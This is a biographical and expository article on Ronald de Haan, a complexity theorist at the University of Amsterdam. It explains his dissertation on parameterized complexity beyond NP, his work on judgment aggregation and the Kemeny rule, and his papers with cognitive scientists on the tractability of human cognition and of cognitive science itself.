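# Ronald de Haan: complexity theorist at the University of Amsterdam

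## Career, collaborators and field

Ronald de Haan is a Dutch theoretical computer scientist at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) of the University of Amsterdam. He works in computational complexity, which studies how much time a computer needs to solve a problem and which problems no program can solve in a reasonable time. Most of his papers apply this theory to logical reasoning and to collective decisions such as votes and budgets. He has also written a smaller number of papers with cognitive scientists on the limits of human thinking. In one of these, from 2024, he and his co-authors argue that nobody can feasibly obtain human-level AI, a system with a person's general cognitive abilities, by learning it from data.

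### Training and posts

De Haan studied artificial intelligence and linguistics before turning to complexity theory. According to the CV at the end of his dissertation, *Parameterized Complexity in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2016), he received two bachelor's degrees from Utrecht University in 2010, one in Cognitive Artificial Intelligence in April and one in linguistics in July. In October 2012 he completed a master's degree in computational logic, for which he lists three universities: TU Dresden, the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano and TU Wien. He writes in the dissertation's acknowledgments that he did not take to complexity theory when his teachers first introduced it.

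De Haan wrote his dissertation, *Parameterized Complexity in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, in the Algorithms and Complexity Group at TU Wien. Stefan Szeider was his advisor, and Martin Grohe and Reinhard Pichler reviewed the work. The title page is dated 8 November 2016. The dissertation is about a class of problems even harder than those complexity theorists usually treat as hard. Springer published it as a book under the same title in 2019.

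De Haan's dissertation won the E. W. Beth Dissertation Prize for 2017, which he shared with Antoine Amarilli of Télécom ParisTech. The Association for Logic, Language and Information (FoLLI) gives the prize to outstanding doctoral theses in those three fields and named it after the Dutch mathematician Evert Willem Beth, according to TU Wien's *Ronald de Haan wins the Beth Dissertation Prize*. FoLLI's *Past winners of the Beth Prize* lists both winners, but the announcements from Vienna and Amsterdam do not mention Amarilli. The thesis also made the shortlist for the Heinz Zemanek Prize 2018.

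De Haan had visited the ILLC regularly since 2014, and in April 2017 he joined its Computational Social Choice Group as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the ILLC's *Ronald de Haan wins Beth Dissertation Prize*. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) funded him through an Erwin Schrödinger fellowship of €67,100, which ran from 1 April 2017 to 31 March 2019. His project was on judgment aggregation, which combines several people's yes-or-no judgments on logically linked statements into one consistent set.

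De Haan's latest rank on the public record is assistant professor at the ILLC. He describes himself that way on his personal page, *Ronald de Haan*, and a second profile with the same title still listed that rank in June 2025. Neither of these pages gives a date of appointment. The University of Amsterdam's *Dr. R. (Ronald) de Haan* and the ILLC's staff entry, *Dr Ronald de Haan*, list no rank, but the ILLC entry places him in the institute's Theoretical Computer Science unit, with a secondary affiliation in Mathematical and Computational Logic. He must have been appointed between April 2017, when he arrived as a postdoc, and October 2024, when his personal page already showed the title. In February 2020 he was the contact for a doctoral vacancy in the group, which suggests but does not prove that he held a staff post by then.

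### Doctoral students and co-authors

De Haan's university profile lists four doctoral theses, all of which he co-supervised. The main supervisor was Ulle Endriss, a professor at the ILLC who works on computational social choice, the study of collective decisions with the tools of computer science. The ILLC's *26 November 2021, PhD Defense, Sirin Botan* (2021) lists de Haan as co-supervisor of Botan's thesis on voting procedures that resist manipulation. The University of Amsterdam's *Variations on Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the notice for Simon Rey's defence, lists de Haan and Jan Maly as co-supervisors. De Haan and Aybüke Özgün co-supervised Daira Pinto Prieto's thesis on uncertain evidence, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Combining Uncertain Evidence. Logic and Complexity* (2024). He was the only co-supervisor of Julian Chingoma, according to the University of Amsterdam's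 *On Proportionality in Complex Domains* (2025).

His co-authors fall into fairly separate groups. He works with Szeider on complexity theory itself, mainly defining new classes of problems and sorting known problems into them. Their reference list, *A Compendium of Parameterized Problems at Higher Levels of the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2019), classifies problems by whether one particular approach to solving them can work.

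De Haan's largest group of collaborators works on collective decisions. He and Endriss have written about judgment aggregation since 2015, and later wrote with Rey about participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city spends part of its money. He and Marija Slavkovik have written about the computing time that judgment aggregation takes, software methods for it, and egalitarian versions of it. He and Haris Aziz study the related problem of how to allocate goods, or match people to one another, when the participants' preferences are uncertain.

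He writes about cognition with Iris van Rooij, Patricia Rich, Todd Wareham and Mark Blokpoel. They ask whether a mind could carry out the computations that a psychological theory ascribes to it, and how hard it is for scientists to find such theories. Van Rooij co-authored six of the nearly fifty publications on his university profile, including the 2024 paper on human-level AI. De Haan's name has come up in public arguments about AI because of that paper, though it is not typical of his work.

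### The basic concepts of complexity theory

All of this work uses the same few concepts, starting with running time. Complexity theorists count the steps an algorithm takes and ask how the count grows with the size of the input, n. Suppose one algorithm needs n² steps and another needs 2ⁿ. At n = 50, the first takes 2,500 steps and the second about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes the first in a few millionths of a second and the second in 13 days. At n = 60, the first still takes a few millionths of a second, but the second takes more than 36 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times as fast only lets the exponential algorithm handle inputs of size 60 in the time it used to need for 50.

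A running time is polynomial if it grows like n raised to a fixed power, such as n² or n³, and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Theorists formally treat "polynomial" as meaning "feasible". De Haan acknowledges in the dissertation that the match is loose, since n¹⁰⁰⁰ is also polynomial but is infeasible even at n = 2. He defends the convention partly because it gives a well-behaved theory, and partly because a proof that no polynomial algorithm exists also rules out every practical polynomial one.

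The step count is normally the worst case, the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of size n. Someone who looks for a name in an unsorted list of 50 may find it on the first line, but the worst-case count is 50. A low worst-case bound guarantees that the algorithm is fast on every input of that size, but a high one means only that some inputs, perhaps very few, are hard.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. For example, a traveller might want to know whether some route through 50 given cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up the distances, but finding one is harder because the number of possible routes is enormous.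 Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. They have no proof, and de Haan calls this arguably the most important open problem in his field.

Without a proof, theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction translates each input of one problem into an input of a second problem with the same answer, and the translation must run in polynomial time. For example, a host may have to seat ten guests at three tables so that no two enemies share a table. The host can translate this problem into a logical formula built from thirty true-or-false statements, one for each guest and table, such as "Anna sits at table 1". The formula combines the conditions that every guest sits at some table and that, for each pair of enemies and each table, at most one of the two sits there. It can be made true exactly when a good seating exists. Anyone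 who can solve such formulas can therefore solve seating problems, so the formulas are at least as hard as the seating. To show that a new problem is hard, theorists must translate a problem already thought to be hard into the new one, not the other way round.

The formula problem in this example is SAT, short for satisfiability: deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a formula can be set so that the whole formula is true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)" is satisfiable, because it is true when y and z are both true. If the condition "not z" is added, no setting works. The obvious method is to try every setting, but a formula with 50 variables has 2⁵⁰ of them. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so a polynomial algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Problems in NP to which all other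 NP problems reduce are NP-complete. Theorists call them intractable because, assuming that P and NP differ, no algorithm solves them in polynomial time in the worst case.

An intractability proof leaves open how hard a problem is on the inputs that people actually have. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers every day to solve very large SAT problems from hardware design, software design and planning. They are often quick, although every known solver takes exponential time on some inputs. De Haan writes in his dissertation that worst-case theory cannot yet satisfactorily explain why the solvers do so well. In a 2025 paper with Ari Conati, Andreas Niskanen and Matti Järvisalo, he used SAT solvers to divide goods so that nobody envies another person's share.

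Some problems appear to be harder than anything in NP. The Polynomial Hierarchy is a ladder of classes that sorts them by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. NP is on the first rung because its problems ask only whether a solution exists. The second rung includes questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y ...?" For example, a program with rules about diseases and symptoms might explain a patient's fever by finding a set of diseases such that the fever follows in every situation that fits the rules. Even checking a proposed set means ruling out every counterexample, which can take exponential time. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP*, de Haan and Szeider (2013) point out that many basic reasoning problems lie on this rung or higher. These problems cannot be translated into SAT in polynomial time unless the hierarchy collapses,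 meaning that all rungs above some level are the same class, which most theorists do not expect.

Parameterized complexity offers a way around some of these hardness results. Ordinary worst-case analysis uses only the input's size, but people who need to solve a problem usually know more about the input. The theory therefore adds a second number, the parameter k, which measures some feature that tends to be small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (fpt) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f is any computable function. The running time may then grow very fast with k, but only polynomially with n. Suppose a SAT formula has 1,000 variables, and giving any values to a certain ten of them leaves a formula that is easy to solve. A program can try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of those ten and solve an easy formula each time, instead of facing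 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings of all the variables.

The exponent of n must not depend on k. De Haan compares the running times 2ᵏ · n² and nᵏ. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the first comes to about a billion steps, which takes one second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. The second comes to 10³⁰ steps, which would take around 30 trillion years. Both are polynomial in n for any fixed k, but only the first counts as fpt. An fpt algorithm can still be slow, because f may grow so fast that the algorithm is useless at k = 4. De Haan observes, though, that for many problems researchers have later found versions with a reasonable f.

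Nearly all hardness results in this field depend on unproven assumptions. Two widely supported ones are that P differs from NP and that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Some of de Haan's theorems need less common assumptions, and in his dissertation he asks readers to be skeptical of these. He argues that the work is useful either way, because refuting such an assumption would be a major discovery about the hierarchy.

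### What "AI" means in his work

On his personal page, de Haan lists AI first among the fields to which he applies complexity theory, followed by computational logic and knowledge representation and reasoning. In most of his papers, AI means something older than the chatbots and neural networks that a reader in 2026 is likely to think of. Knowledge representation means writing down facts and rules in a formal language, as in the example of the fever, so that a program can derive conclusions from them. The AI problems in his dissertation are of this type: finding explanations, planning a sequence of actions, and repairing a set of contradictory statements. A person supplies the rules, so the system doesn't have to learn them from examples.

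The Amsterdam group uses the word in much the same way. In the 2020 vacancy notice, *PhD position in Computational Social Choice*, de Haan wrote that the group regularly publishes in the leading AI conferences and journals. His keywords were decision theory, game theory, social choice theory, AI, multiagent systems (several programs or people acting in a shared setting) and knowledge representation. He did not list machine learning, and no title on his university publication list mentions neural networks or training a model.

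In their 2024 paper, de Haan, van Rooij and others use "AI" in the now common sense of systems that acquire their abilities from data. The paper's central claim is a theorem about how hard a certain learning problem is, so de Haan's expertise in the mathematics of intractability is relevant. He has no comparable record of building or testing such systems.

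## The dissertation and its use in collective decisions

De Haan's dissertation is about problems at the second level of the Polynomial Hierarchy, such as finding an explanation for a fever. These problems have no polynomial-time translation into SAT unless the hierarchy collapses, so programmers cannot simply use a SAT solver on them. In *Parameterized Complexity Classes Beyond Para-NP*, de Haan and Szeider (2017) write that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, while the programs available for harder problems perform far less well. In the dissertation, de Haan studies when these problems can be translated into SAT if the translation may take fpt time instead of polynomial time.

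### Translating harder problems into SAT

An fpt-reduction to SAT is a translation into SAT that runs in fpt time. Johannes Fichte and Szeider had already built such a translation for one problem, and Andreas Pfandler, Stefan Rümmele and Szeider for another. De Haan set out to develop a general theory of which problems and parameters allow such a reduction, including ways to prove that none exists.

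The simplest positive example starts from a statement of the form "there is an X such that for all Y, F holds", where X and Y are groups of true-or-false variables and F is a formula about them. SAT can express "there is" but not "for all", so the translation removes "for all" by writing out F once for each setting of Y and joining the copies with "and". If F means "exactly one of x and y is true", it becomes "not x" when y is true and "x" when y is false. The joined formula is "x and not x", which is unsatisfiable because no single value of x works for both values of y. If F is "x or y" instead, the joined formula simplifies to "x", and setting x to true satisfies it.

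Each variable in Y doubles the number of copies. Ten variables give 1,024 copies, which a solver may well be able to handle if F is short, but fifty give about 10¹⁵, which is far too many. The number of variables in Y is therefore a useful parameter when it is small, even if the rest of the formula is large. De Haan shows that the method also works for longer chains of "there is" and "for all", although without the parameter that problem is at least as hard as any in the hierarchy.

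A translation can exist even when Y is large, if the variables in Y interact in a simple way. To capture this, de Haan writes F as a list of terms, at least one of which must be true, and draws a graph that links each variable to the terms in which it occurs. The treewidth of a graph measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid with n points on each side has treewidth n. If the graph has low treewidth once the X variables are deleted, an fpt-reduction to SAT exists.

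Deleting the Y variables and measuring the graph that remains gives a useless parameter, because any formula of this type can be rewritten so that the parameter equals 1. The rewriting adds a copy of each X variable to Y, replaces the X variables in F with their copies, and requires F to hold only when every copy agrees with its original. Each original variable is then connected only to its copy, so deleting the Y variables splits the graph into small pieces. Since every formula of this type can be rewritten this way, an fpt-reduction to SAT for this parameter would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. *A Compendium of Parameterized Problems at Higher Levels of the Polynomial Hierarchy* opens with these two parameters to show that small differences in the choice of parameter matter.

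### The classes between the first and second rungs

Other parameters fall in between. For them a translation exists at each fixed value of k, but its running time grows like nᵏ, so it does not count as fpt. In a planning problem, for example, a robot might have to cross a building without knowing which of 50 doors are locked. It needs a plan that works for every combination of locked and unlocked doors.

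If only a few doors are uncertain, the program can write out one copy of the problem per combination, as above, and de Haan proves that an fpt-reduction to SAT exists. If instead all 50 doors are uncertain but at most three differ from what the robot expects, there are 20,876 combinations to write out, which is still manageable. With 1,000 doors there are about 167 million, and each further deviation multiplies the number again by up to several hundred. The growth is similar when the limit is on the length of the plan. With 100 possible actions there are 10 billion plans of five steps, and for each one the program has to check that no combination of doors makes it fail.

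De Haan argues that problems of this in-between type are not complete for any of the complexity classes known at the time, given certain assumptions. He therefore defined new classes, using a version of "there is an X such that for all Y, F holds" in which k limits one of the two groups of variables:

- In Σ₂ᵖ[k∗], exactly k of the variables in X must be true, and F must hold for every setting of Y.
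- In Σ₂ᵖ[∗k], X may take any setting, and F only has to hold for those settings of Y in which exactly k variables are true.

A problem belongs to one of these classes if an fpt-reduction translates it into the corresponding formula problem. It is complete for the class if every other problem in the class also translates into it. The robot's problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ[k∗] when the number of steps is limited, and for a class of the ∗k type when the number of unexpected doors is limited.

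There are several ∗k classes, because the difficulty seems to depend on how many layers of large "and" and "or" operations F contains. De Haan proves that all versions of k∗, however, are the same class. His proof adds a variable to Y for every intermediate result in the computation of F, which reduces any F to a list of terms with at most three variables each. This works only if any number of variables in Y can be true, which the ∗k classes do not allow.

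If a problem is complete for one of these classes, a programmer has good reason to stop looking for an fpt-reduction to SAT with that parameter. For Σ₂ᵖ[k∗], such a reduction would imply that NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Few theorists expect the two classes to be equal. For the ∗k classes the evidence is weaker. A reduction would make it possible to translate certain second-rung formulas into SAT in subexponential time, which grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of n. De Haan assumes that this is impossible, but this is one of the assumptions he warns readers about. Under a similar assumption, even an fpt algorithm that calls a SAT solver many times cannot solve these problems. The programmer can still look for a different parameter, or accept a running time of nᵏ if k is only 2 or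 3.

### Answer set programming as a test case

De Haan uses one problem throughout the dissertation to test his classes. It comes from disjunctive answer set programming, in which a person writes rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. A small program might have three rules:

1. The alarm rang.
2. If the alarm rang, there is a fire or a fault.
3. If there is a fire and no sign of a fault, call the fire brigade.

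This program has two answer sets. One contains the alarm, the fire and the call, and the other contains the alarm and the fault. An answer set must satisfy the rules and contain nothing unnecessary, so a set with both a fire and a fault does not qualify. Deciding whether a program has an answer set belongs on the second rung because it means deciding whether there is a set of facts such that all smaller sets break a rule.

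The answer depends heavily on the parameter. In the table, a fact is "open" if a simple preliminary check does not show that every answer set must contain it. A rule is open if all the facts in its conclusion are open.

| Parameter | Result in de Haan's dissertation |
|---|---|
| Facts to delete so that no rule has "or" in its conclusion | fpt-reduction to SAT |
| Open facts | fpt-reduction to a formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is no answer set |
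| Open rules | complete for Σ₂ᵖ[k∗] |
| Rules with "or" in their conclusion | complete for the hardest ∗k class |
| Largest number of times any fact occurs | no easier than without a parameter |

Open rules can allow far more candidate answer sets than open facts. Ten open facts allow at most 1,024 candidates, since each fact is either in or out. An open rule contributes at most one fact from its conclusion, but that conclusion may list hundreds. Five open rules with 200 facts each allow about 330 billion candidates. The last parameter in the table fails because anyone can replace a frequent fact with several copies and add rules that make the copies equivalent, so that no fact occurs more than three times.

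The dissertation's appendix lists every problem it studies in this way, with the parameter and the resulting class. De Haan and Szeider published a similar list in 2019, a compendium arranged by subject and again by complexity. A developer can use such a list to see which features of a problem are worth exploiting. One entry in the appendix concerns colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours have the same colour. The problem is to decide whether every colouring of some of the end points can be extended to the whole network. An fpt-reduction to SAT exists if the network has few end points. If it has many but only a few of them are coloured in advance, the problem is complete for the "for all, there is" counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ[k∗]. Limiting the number of neighbours each point has does not help.

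### What the theory can tell a programmer

An fpt-reduction guarantees that the translation will not take too long when k is small and f is reasonable, but not that the solver will then handle the formula quickly. The dissertation also treats all NP-complete problems as interchangeable targets, because each translates into the others in polynomial time. De Haan points out that in practice it can make a huge difference whether a program uses a SAT solver or a solver for integer linear programming, which optimises a sum under linear constraints. His definition also does not separately limit the number of variables in the new formula, although more variables give the solver a larger space to search.

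For these reasons, de Haan and Szeider call fpt-reductions to SAT promising results that engineers might start from, but advise against treating them as proof that a problem is tractable. Their best practical example is bounded model checking, which companies use to look for errors in hardware and software. It encodes the search for a faulty sequence of steps as a SAT formula, and for some types of error this encoding is an fpt-reduction. The example shows that such reductions can be very useful. But engineers developed the method before anyone described it in these terms, so it is not evidence that the new theory helps people find such reductions. The dissertation is purely mathematical and leaves experiments to later work.

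### Judgment aggregation

One chapter of the dissertation applies the theory to judgment aggregation. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid (p), whether the defendant broke it (q), and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both (p and q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
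| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the judges accept that the contract was valid, and most accept that the defendant broke it, but most reject liability. These majority positions are inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent.

A court could avoid the problem by using majority votes only for sets of statements on which it can never occur. A set is safe if every contradictory selection of its statements and their negations includes two that contradict each other or one that contradicts itself. The judges' statements don't meet this condition, because "p", "q" and "not (p and q)" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

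Testing for safety is a problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. De Haan shows that it becomes easier when there are few statements, even if each one is long. A program can check every selection of three or more statements with two SAT solver calls each, which takes fewer than 120,000 calls for ten statements. Short statements, or variables that each occur only a few times, do not make the problem easier, because many short statements can still interact in complicated ways.

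Another option is to replace the majority vote with a rule that always gives a consistent result. The Kemeny rule chooses the consistent set of judgments with the least total disagreement, counting one point each time a judge disagrees with it on a statement. In the example there are four consistent sets:

| p, q, p and q | Disagreements with A, B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
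| yes, no, no | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |

The first three tie, so the court needs another rule to choose between them. The majority view would score only 3, but the Kemeny rule excludes it because it is inconsistent.

The table is easy to fill in for three statements, but the number of possible sets doubles with each independent statement. Finding a Kemeny outcome is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, which lies between the first and second rungs. It contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a number of calls to a SAT solver that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. For nine judges and 20 statements, the total disagreement is between 0 and 180. A program first checks whether a consistent set exists with a total of at most 90, and then keeps halving the range. Eight calls are enough to find the minimum, and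 one more determines whether some set with that total includes, say, a finding of liability.

Endriss and de Haan published a hardness proof for the Kemeny rule in 2015. De Haan modified it in his dissertation to show that the problem stays just as hard with only three judges. With many judges, it is also no easier when any two of them disagree on at most four statements. It does become easier when both the number of judges and the disagreement between them are small. The court could always adopt one judge's opinion. That judge then has no disagreements with the court, and each of the others has at most h, the largest number of disagreements between any two judges. With p judges, the minimum total is therefore at most h · (p − 1). In the example this gives 2 · 2 = 4, which is the minimum. The program only has to search up to that bound, however many statements there are.

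Having few statements makes the problem easier, even without other restrictions. For ten statements, a program can list all 1,024 combinations of yes and no, use a SAT solver to discard the inconsistent ones, and count the disagreements for each of the rest. If the statements and any extra rule about which outcomes are allowed are also short, the program can check consistency without a solver, and the whole problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

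The difficulty also depends on how the court writes down its problem. So far each statement has been a logical formula, which may contain variables that nobody votes on, so even checking one combination for consistency can be a SAT problem. The court could instead give each statement a plain variable and write one constraint that links them, such as "r is true exactly when p and q are both true". A program can then check a combination by filling in the values, and a small number of statements is enough to make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. However, rewriting formulas as a single constraint can make the input much longer.

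Judges may also have a reason to lie. Suppose Judge B mainly wants the defendant to escape liability. With honest votes, the three-way tie leaves a finding of liability possible. If B falsely votes no on all three statements, the totals in the table become 5, 5, 3 and 4. The only Kemeny outcome is then "no, yes, no", and the defendant is not liable. To find such a manipulation, a program must determine whether there is a false vote for which all resulting outcomes suit the judge. This problem again has the "there is, for all" form. Bribery is a similar problem, in which an outsider pays several judges to change their votes. De Haan worked on SAT-based methods for manipulation and bribery with Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo in 2024, a year before their paper on dividing goods without envy.

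## Complexity proofs about human cognition

De Haan's papers on the mind belong to a research programme that others started. Van Rooij and Wareham had been using parameterized complexity to analyse psychological theories since at least 2008. De Haan's early work near this field was on language, and included a 2015 paper with Jakub Szymanik on Ramsey quantifiers, which occur in statements such as "at least half of the guests all know one another". By September 2018 he was working with van Rooij, who listed him and Szymanik as collaborators in the talk *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (2018). Their first joint papers appeared in 2019.

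### The tractable cognition thesis

These papers share the premise, set out in van Rooij's 2008 article *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, that a theory of a mental capacity is implausible if no brain could compute what it postulates in a realistic time. Psychologists often first describe a capacity as a function from inputs to outputs and leave the procedure for later. In a theory of choice, for example, the input might be a situation and a list of possible actions, and the output the action with the highest expected benefit. A proof that such a function is intractable applies to brains only under the invariance thesis, the assumption that any realistic computing device can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown.

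Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, recommend revising an intractable theory rather than defending it with the common response that people use heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are usually good enough. A quick rule that always gave the theory's output would contradict the hardness proof. If the rule sometimes gives a different output, people do not compute the function the theory describes.

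### Adapting a toolbox of simple rules

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that people have an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, simple rules that evolution or learning has fitted to their surroundings. One such rule is to expect the more famous tennis player to win. Each rule is easy to apply, but *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), which de Haan co-authored, examines how hard it is to assemble a good toolbox.

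In their model, an environment is a set of situations, each with certain events and a list of satisfactory actions. A rule is an ordered list of cues with an action for each, plus a default, for example "if the stranger smiles, trust them; if they ask for money, refuse; otherwise wait". The first cue that applies determines the action. A toolbox consists of such rules and another list of the same kind that selects which rule to use. Its "ecological rationality" is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. Toolbox Adaptation is the problem of finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given minimum ecological rationality.

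Twenty cues can be ordered in 2.4 quintillion ways, but that alone does not make the problem hard, since a computer can instantly alphabetise twenty names, which have just as many possible orders. The hardness proof is a reduction from Dominating Set, the NP-hard problem of deciding, for instance, whether a town can place k fire stations so that every district either has a station or borders one that does.

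In a simple version of the translation, each district becomes a situation, and the events in it stand for the district itself and its neighbours. The action "go" is right in all of these situations. One extra situation has no events, and only "stay" is right there. A single rule with at most k cues can handle every situation if and only if k stations are enough, because the cues must stand for districts that together cover the town.

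Maria Otworowska and colleagues had published this hardness result in 2018. The paper with de Haan examines whether plausible extra assumptions remove it. One is that the environment allows a good toolbox. If a fast algorithm could find a good toolbox whenever one existed, it could also be used to solve SAT. Anyone could translate a SAT formula into an environment, run the algorithm and check whether it returned a good toolbox. The formula would be satisfiable if it did and unsatisfiable if it did not.

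The problem is also no easier when the environment changes gradually. A fast algorithm that could repair a toolbox after every small change to the environment could also solve the original problem quickly, by starting from a tiny environment and adding one event, action or situation at a time. A small change may require rearranging the whole toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

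These theorems hold for any fixed minimum score above zero. The problem also stays hard with only two actions, exactly one of which is right in each situation, as long as the minimum is above 0.5. Someone who always takes the action that is right more often scores at least 0.5.

Rich and colleagues conclude that the toolbox theory is incomplete. People may have such a toolbox, but an appeal to evolution does not yet explain how they got it. They compare this to a coin that lands tails 100 times in a row. A fair coin could do so by luck, but an observer who did not know the coin was fair would look for another explanation.

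The companion paper, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), by Rich, Blokpoel, de Haan and van Rooij, extends the argument to the theory that people make the best possible use of limited computing resources and the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Like the toolbox theory, both explain how thinking can be easy by assuming that evolution designed the mind, but the design problem is intractable in all three cases.

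Under classical rationality, by contrast, people always choose the action with the highest expected benefit. Evolution would only have to supply one short program that compares all the options, but running it would take far too long. The paper infers that the other theories move the difficulty from thinking to evolution without removing it. The randomness of mutation does not change this, because under another widely held assumption, randomised algorithms can solve no more problems in polynomial time than ordinary ones.

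### Restrictions that make adaptation feasible

De Haan's specialism is finding out which parameters make a hard problem easier. For the toolbox, Marieke Sweers, later a co-author of the 2019 paper, had answered part of this question in a master's thesis that Otworowska, Wareham and van Rooij supervised. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, obtained these results:

| What is limited | Is there an fpt algorithm for finding a toolbox? |
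|---|---|
| Number of rules, cues per rule, total cues and minimum score, even all together | No, under a standard assumption |
| Pieces of information in the environment and number of actions | Yes |
| Groups of fully correlated pieces of information and number of actions | Yes |
| Either measure of information and number of satisfactory actions per situation | Yes |
| Pieces of information alone, or actions alone | Left open |

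A small toolbox does not help because its few cues still have to be chosen from a large environment. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five cues out of 1,000, and adding a sixth cue multiplies that number by 166. This is the same nᵏ growth as in the robot's planning problem.

A simple environment does help. With i yes-or-no pieces of information, there are at most 2ⁱ situations. The number of toolboxes worth considering then depends only on i and the number of actions, so a program can test them all. If some pieces of information always go together, the program can keep one from each group and ignore the others. The algorithm is still slow because, by Sweers's count, five pieces of information and ten actions allow up to 10 trillion versions of a single rule.

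Sweers doubts that people live in environments with little information, since the front page of one newspaper contains more than a hundred pieces of information. It is more plausible that information falls into a few correlated groups. But real information is often only partly correlated, and the thesis does not analyse that case. The thesis therefore identifies conditions under which people could have acquired a toolbox, but does not establish whether those conditions hold.

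### Inferring a theory from behaviour

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) apply the tractability premise to scientists as well as to the people scientists study. They imagine a researcher, Dr. Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and the behaviour that occurred in each. The task is to find a function consistent with both the list and the researcher's background assumptions, and to describe it briefly enough for publication. For example, Dr. Conjectura might assume that people choose any option whose value to them reaches some minimum, and then look for values and a minimum that fit the recorded choices. In another version of the task, the description must be an algorithm that produces the behaviour.

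The theorems are the same for both versions. If a description may have any length, no algorithm can solve the problem for some scientific languages. A length limit makes the problem solvable, because there are only finitely many descriptions to try. But for some languages it is still intractable, even if every candidate function is easy to compute. Checking a proposed theory against the data takes only polynomial time.

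The restriction to some languages matters because, under the paper's definition, a theory that allowed every behaviour in every situation would be consistent with any data. The problem is therefore hard only if the background assumptions exclude such theories. The authors argue that the result still applies to any serious theory of the mind, because it holds even for systems with few internal states and simple rules.

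They conclude that better data and statistics cannot turn cognitive science into an efficient routine, and they recommend that researchers tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches. The theorems support the warning better than the recommendation. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps for n observations would need about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for 500 observations, too many even for a community with one processor per atom in the universe. More variety may raise the chance that somebody happens to find a good theory, which others can then check, but it does not make the search feasible.

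### Scaling up models of language evolution

De Haan's other 2021 paper in this field, *Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?* (Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues), is about whether computer models of language evolution could ever handle a vocabulary of realistic size. In these models, each generation learns its language from the one before. Researchers have used them to show, for example, that systematic structure can emerge from a trade-off between how easy a language is to learn and how much it can express, but the simulated languages often have only a handful of words.

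They treat a language as a grid that records which signals can stand for which things. A child observes some signals together with the things they refer to, then adopts the language that is most probable given these observations and its prior expectations about what languages are like. With 50 signals and 25 things, the grid has 1,250 yes-or-no entries, which allow about 1.9 × 10³⁷⁶ languages. If every neuron of seven billion people tested a million languages per second for 20 million years, they would test fewer than 10⁴³.

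The paper proves that finding the most probable language is NP-hard, even if the child makes only one observation and its expectations are easy to compute. So even passing a language from one parent to one child is intractable. One way to see why is to treat each entry in the grid as a true-or-false variable and suppose the child favours languages whose entries make a certain formula true. Finding the most probable language then amounts to solving SAT, even though checking one language against the formula is easy.

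Real children are unlikely to have expectations like these. Woensdregt and colleagues suggest keeping the model but adding realistic limits on its inputs, and using parameterized complexity to prove that learning is fpt under those limits. They do not identify any such limits.

Van Trijp (2022), of Sony's Computer Science Laboratories in Paris, calls the criticism misleading in *On Scaling and Models of Language Evolution*. Van Trijp argues that it applies only to models in which people pass on a language as a whole, which makes the number of possible languages in those models so large. According to van Trijp, decades of research on "language games", which treats language as a complex adaptive system, has dealt successfully with scaling. The proof does concern only one family of models, so it can be correct without limiting the rest of the field.

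### Unusual inputs and approximate answers

The hard inputs in all these proofs might never occur in real life. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out in 2010 that modellers expect almost every interesting problem to take more than polynomial time in the worst case. If so, worst-case hardness cannot separate good theories of cognition from bad ones. In the toolbox paper, Rich and colleagues accept that their results may depend on unusual inputs, but reply that supporters of a theory should then specify which inputs occur, so that somebody can prove the theory tractable for those.

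This is a fair demand to make of an explanation, but making it means giving up the stronger claim that no brain could do what the theory describes. SAT solvers, for example, are often fast for reasons that theorists cannot fully explain. A mind might likewise cope with the inputs it meets even though nobody has identified what makes them easy.

People might also get by with approximate answers. Some of the theorems already allow for this. A toolbox may fail in most situations and still reach a low minimum score, and Rich and colleagues report that Dr. Conjectura's problem stays intractable even if a theory has to fit only half of the data. For language learning, Woensdregt and colleagues rely on the general observation that intractable problems are typically hard to approximate well. This argument is weaker because there are exceptions. For example, packing the most valuable items into a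 bag with a weight limit is NP-hard, but fast algorithms can get as close to the best answer as the user likes.

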